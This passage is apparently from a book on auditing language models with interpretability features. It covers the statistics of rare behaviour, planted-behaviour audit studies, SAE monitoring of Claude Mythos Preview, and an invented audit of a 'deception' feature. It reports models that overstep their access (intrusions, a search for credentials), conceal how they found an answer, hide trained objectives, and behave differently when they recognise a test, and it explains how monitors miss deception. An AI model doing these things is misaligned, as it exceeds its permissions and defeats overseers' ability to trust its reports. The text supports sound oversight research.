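A neuroscientist usually wants to know what a neuron responds to in general. If a V4 neuron that prefers glossy, round shapes also responds to one unrelated picture in a million, the usual description of it is still good. A safety auditor often needs to know about the rare exceptions. If one prompt in a million makes a model sabotage its user's work, that prompt may matter more than the other 999,999. A description of what a unit usually responds to isn't enough to determine whether such a prompt exists.

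### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a unit that detects sabotage stays inactive on all of an auditor's n test prompts. If a share p of such prompts would activate it, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a unit doesn't activate on any of a million test prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it activates on fewer than about 3 prompts per million. That rate still allows up to about 3,000 activations in a billion user queries. Lowering the limit to one activation per billion queries would take about 3 billion test prompts with no activations.

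The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the queries the model will receive, so testing a million English prompts puts no limit on the rate among Hindi ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar problem. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which Claude also had internet access, so checking the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

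A model's replies are partly random, so testing a prompt a few times can miss rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produced harmful replies only after 10,000 or more attempts. A unit's value on the prompt is the same each time, but its value on the reply depends on what the model writes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict rare behaviour from small samples by estimating how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted reply. With 1,000 prompts, it measures how this probability grows from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%, then extends the trend to the top 0.001%, which would matter in a deployment with 100,000 queries. The forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. An auditor could try the same with a unit's activations, because prompts that almost reach the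 alarm threshold give some information about those that would exceed it. But if a secret password triggers the behaviour, ordinary prompts may show no trend.

A model could also deliberately misbehave so rarely that testers would be unlikely to see it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of this ability, in which testers asked the model to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts it should have done so about 40 times. It did so 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, twice when the prompt contained a random string, and never in the other three versions of the test. The model was poor at misbehaving at a chosen low rate, at least when it had to find its own method.

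### Audits in which someone knows the answer

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether the methods reveal it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in the image classifier ResNet-50. Four were small patches (such as a smiley face), four were visual styles (such as wood grain), and four were everyday objects. For example, they trained the network to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

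They then used nine methods to construct images that would produce each wrong label. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the visual styles. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though not by a significant margin. This fits the earlier advice to run searches with different priors.

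Casper and colleagues used activation maximisation on the output unit for the wrong label and on the ten inner neurons that most increased its activation. The images for the inner neurons were less helpful than those for the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, each of which also responds to irrelevant things.

A real audit would be harder because the searches were given the wrong label to aim for, and people saw the correct answer among the options. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Text searches have also had trouble with planted triggers, as in the ten ContextBench tasks that used them.

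*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but with only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Such exercises are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

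Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

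| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to generate varied inputs, and none examines the internals of the model being tested. This suggests that the range of inputs mattered more in these tests than access to activations.

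SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and 1 of 16 without. The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those topics. A gap this large on a single model is unlikely to be chance, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose the example from many comparisons. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

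The way the agent used SAEs may explain some of the failures. It saw the features that were most active on 50 general questions, so a behaviour that those questions didn't trigger might not show up. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that read or changed activations helped the agent find this behaviour. When the model had to write the users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

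A relevant label can also fail to help. One model hard-coded the expected answers to programming tests, and one of its SAE features was labeled as representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this label but then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Training models more strongly against confessing made them harder to audit. Tools that use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. All the main results come from one base model and a fairly small agent. A more capable agent might make better use of SAE features. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in activations, so problems that arise during ordinary training may be harder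 to find.

### Feature labels in system cards and risk reports

Despite these mixed results, developers have begun to use feature labels when assessing new models. Anthropic listed SAE features among its tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and two months later used them on a larger scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

Because the threshold for that monitoring was the top 1% of each feature's usual range, each feature flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The true share would be lower if the features tend to activate together. A flag is therefore a reason to read a transcript, not evidence of misconduct, and Anthropic used flags this way.

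Anthropic also tested what some features do by strengthening and weakening them. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this feature made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider it and used ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. The label may correctly describe when the feature is active, but an auditor can't infer from it whether suppressing the feature would make the model safer.

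Another case shows the risk of drawing conclusions from inactive features. An early version of the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying how it had found it. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the broad search was an accident. That may be right, but absorption or a missing feature could also explain why none were active. The evidence of a later cover-up is stronger, because features related to avoiding suspicion were active as the model widened its margin of error, and it wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

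The activation studies used several early versions of the model, so the released version may behave differently. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems it found through the features, but never used the activations directly as a training signal. Training directly against a feature could teach a model to misbehave without activating it, which would make the feature useless for monitoring.

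Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. One uses the results of an alignment assessment. The other three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. Feature labels were one part of the alignment assessment in the Mythos Preview system card. If the August assessment was similar, the argument depends little on any single label.

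METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the published version has no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and says its conclusions stayed the same.

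Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they can't test a feature's label on new inputs. Anthropic gave METR other materials along with an earlier report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in that report generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

### When the model recognises a test

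Audit prompts are often artificial, and a model may behave differently if it recognises them as tests. To check for this in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a language model to translate activations into sentences and looked for descriptions such as "safety evaluation". Anthropic first removed audit scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. Signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test still appeared in 7.6% of its turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. In transcripts of Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview for coding, such signs appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Mythos Preview usually didn't mention the test in its reply.

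These figures are approximate because the translations can contain invented details. The audits also involved more dramatic situations than the coding sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that real work with higher stakes might produce more false signs of test recognition.

To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic weakened three directions related to that recognition in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly. Some of the model's good behaviour in the audits therefore seems to have depended on signs that it was being tested.

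Asking a model whether it recognises a test isn't reliable either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models from four families and found that their internal representations of being tested, their statements about it, and their responses to steering don't always agree.

Unit descriptions based on tests of deception can be wrong because these tests tend to look like tests. A feature that is active in all of them might respond to the artificial setting instead of the deception. A two-by-two test can separate these possibilities by comparing deceptive and honest replies in both artificial and realistic conversations.

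A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An auditor therefore can't dismiss harmful behaviour just because the model may have thought the situation wasn't real.

Neuroscientists have a comparable problem when they record from anaesthetised animals or use artificial stimuli. The ferrets in the experiments described earlier were anaesthetised, so the results might not fully apply to animals that are awake and looking around. The V1 filter that Theunissen and colleagues estimated from gratings predicted responses to natural films poorly. In both fields, the best remedy is to repeat the measurement under natural conditions. For example, Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before a destructive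 action, and let the model continue from there.

Anaesthesia affects an animal regardless of the experimenter's hypothesis, whereas a model can infer from a prompt which behaviour is being tested and change it. This is likely to make the model look safer than it is. Experimenters also know when an animal is anaesthetised, but auditors may not know when a model has recognised a test. However, auditors can weaken the direction that represents test recognition and rerun the same prompt, though this may push the activations outside their natural range.

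### An invented audit of a "deception" feature

This case and its numbers are invented. A company says its chatbot rarely deceives users. Part of its evidence is a monitor that flags any reply in which an SAE feature labelled "deception" activates above 5. Staff reviewed the flagged replies and found no deception. An auditor has to decide whether this supports the claim, and requires in advance that the monitor flag at least 80% of deceptive replies.

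The auditor first checks the label against the unit's 50 strongest examples from each of two datasets. The label fits 46 of the examples from web text but only 29 of those from chat transcripts. Most of the other 21 chat examples are honest answers about crime, such as how burglars choose houses. The auditor then writes 100 replies of each of four kinds and counts how many produce an activation above 5.

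| | About crime | Not about crime |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 74 |
| Honest | 38 | 2 |

Deception activates the feature without any mention of crime, so crime can't be the whole explanation. But crime also has an independent effect, so the auditor changes the working description to "deception or crime".

The auditor next runs two searches with different priors, each from 22 starting points. The unit's highest activation in the datasets is 10. A token search with a fluency penalty reaches 13 with phrases about promising not to tell someone. A language model that writes whole chat replies reaches 11 with a reply that politely declines to reveal a colleague's salary. Both results involve withholding information, but neither involves crime, and the second is honest. The auditor therefore adopts "information that someone withholds or misrepresents" as a new hypothesis and plans to use honest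 refusals as hard negatives.

The auditor then samples replies at different activation levels. In a million real replies, the feature is above zero in 20,000 and above 5 in 1,000. The new description fits 81 of 100 replies sampled from those above 5, but only 30 of 100 sampled from those between zero and 5. Weighted by group size, it fits about 33% of all replies where the feature is above zero. The auditor decides to ignore activations below 5. None of the 100 sampled replies above 5 deceives the user, so by the same rule as before, up to about 3% of the monitor's flags, or 30 in 1,000, could still be deception.

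The main test uses new replies. Half of the deceptive replies come from obvious test scenarios. The auditor makes the other half by editing real conversations so that the reply contradicts what the model had just read.

| New replies | Above 5 |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, in obvious tests | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Deceptive, in edited real conversations | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Honest refusals to reveal something | 57 of 100 (57%) |
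| Random real replies | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) |

The monitor fails because the true rate for edited real conversations, the figure most relevant to actual use, is unlikely to be above about 65%, even allowing for the small sample. Honest refusals activate the feature about as often as realistic deception does, so the auditor drops the label "deception". The new description correctly predicts activity in 121 of the 200 deceptive and withholding replies, so the auditor records it as only partly supported.

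Finally, the auditor tests the feature's effect on the model's output. On prompts that often lead the model to lie, 400 of 1,000 replies are deceptive. Holding the feature at its average value reduces this to 385. Doing the same to each of 20 random features gives between 372 and 421 deceptive replies, so the reduction could easily be chance. Because other features might have compensated, the auditor records the feature's role as unknown. The auditor also rejects a proposal to make the model more honest by suppressing the feature.

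The monitor can still be useful. If one real reply in 100,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain ten deceptive ones. The monitor would flag roughly 1,000 replies, including about five of those ten. Reading the flagged replies would reveal about 500 times as many deceptive replies as reading 1,000 random ones. But in a billion replies, the monitor would miss about 4,800 deceptive ones. The auditor accepts the monitor as a way to choose replies for review, but not as evidence that the chatbot rarely deceives users.

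### What to report about each unit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. A claim about a single unit is narrow enough to state in this way. For each unit it relies on, an audit report should give:

- The exact unit, including the model version, the layer and, for an SAE feature, the SAE and its training data. A label tested on an early version needs checking again on the released one.
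- The reason for choosing the unit, and how many others the auditor tried. The best of 500 candidate features may look good partly by luck.
- The description and the claim it supports. "Active when the model reads about deception", "active when the model deceives" and "makes the model deceive" each need different evidence.
- The inputs used to write and test the description, with their sources, lengths and formats, and whether the model showed signs of recognising a test.
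- The searches, with their priors, the number of starting points, and the highest activation reached compared with the highest on natural inputs.
- The results at each activation level and on hard negatives and random inputs, as counts as well as percentages, together with any alarm threshold.
- The effect of changing the unit, what value replaced the original, and the effect of equally large changes to random units.
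- For any result of "no cases found", the number of inputs, the population they came from, and the highest rate that the result still allows.
- The known failures, including rival descriptions that the auditor couldn't rule out.

The report should also compare the unit with a simpler method. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for this baseline before they count a feature's predictions as even moderate evidence. In the invented case, the auditor could ask a language model to read the same 50 edited conversations and identify the deceptive replies. If the language model caught 35 of them, the feature, which caught 26, would be useful only if it caught some that the language model had missed.
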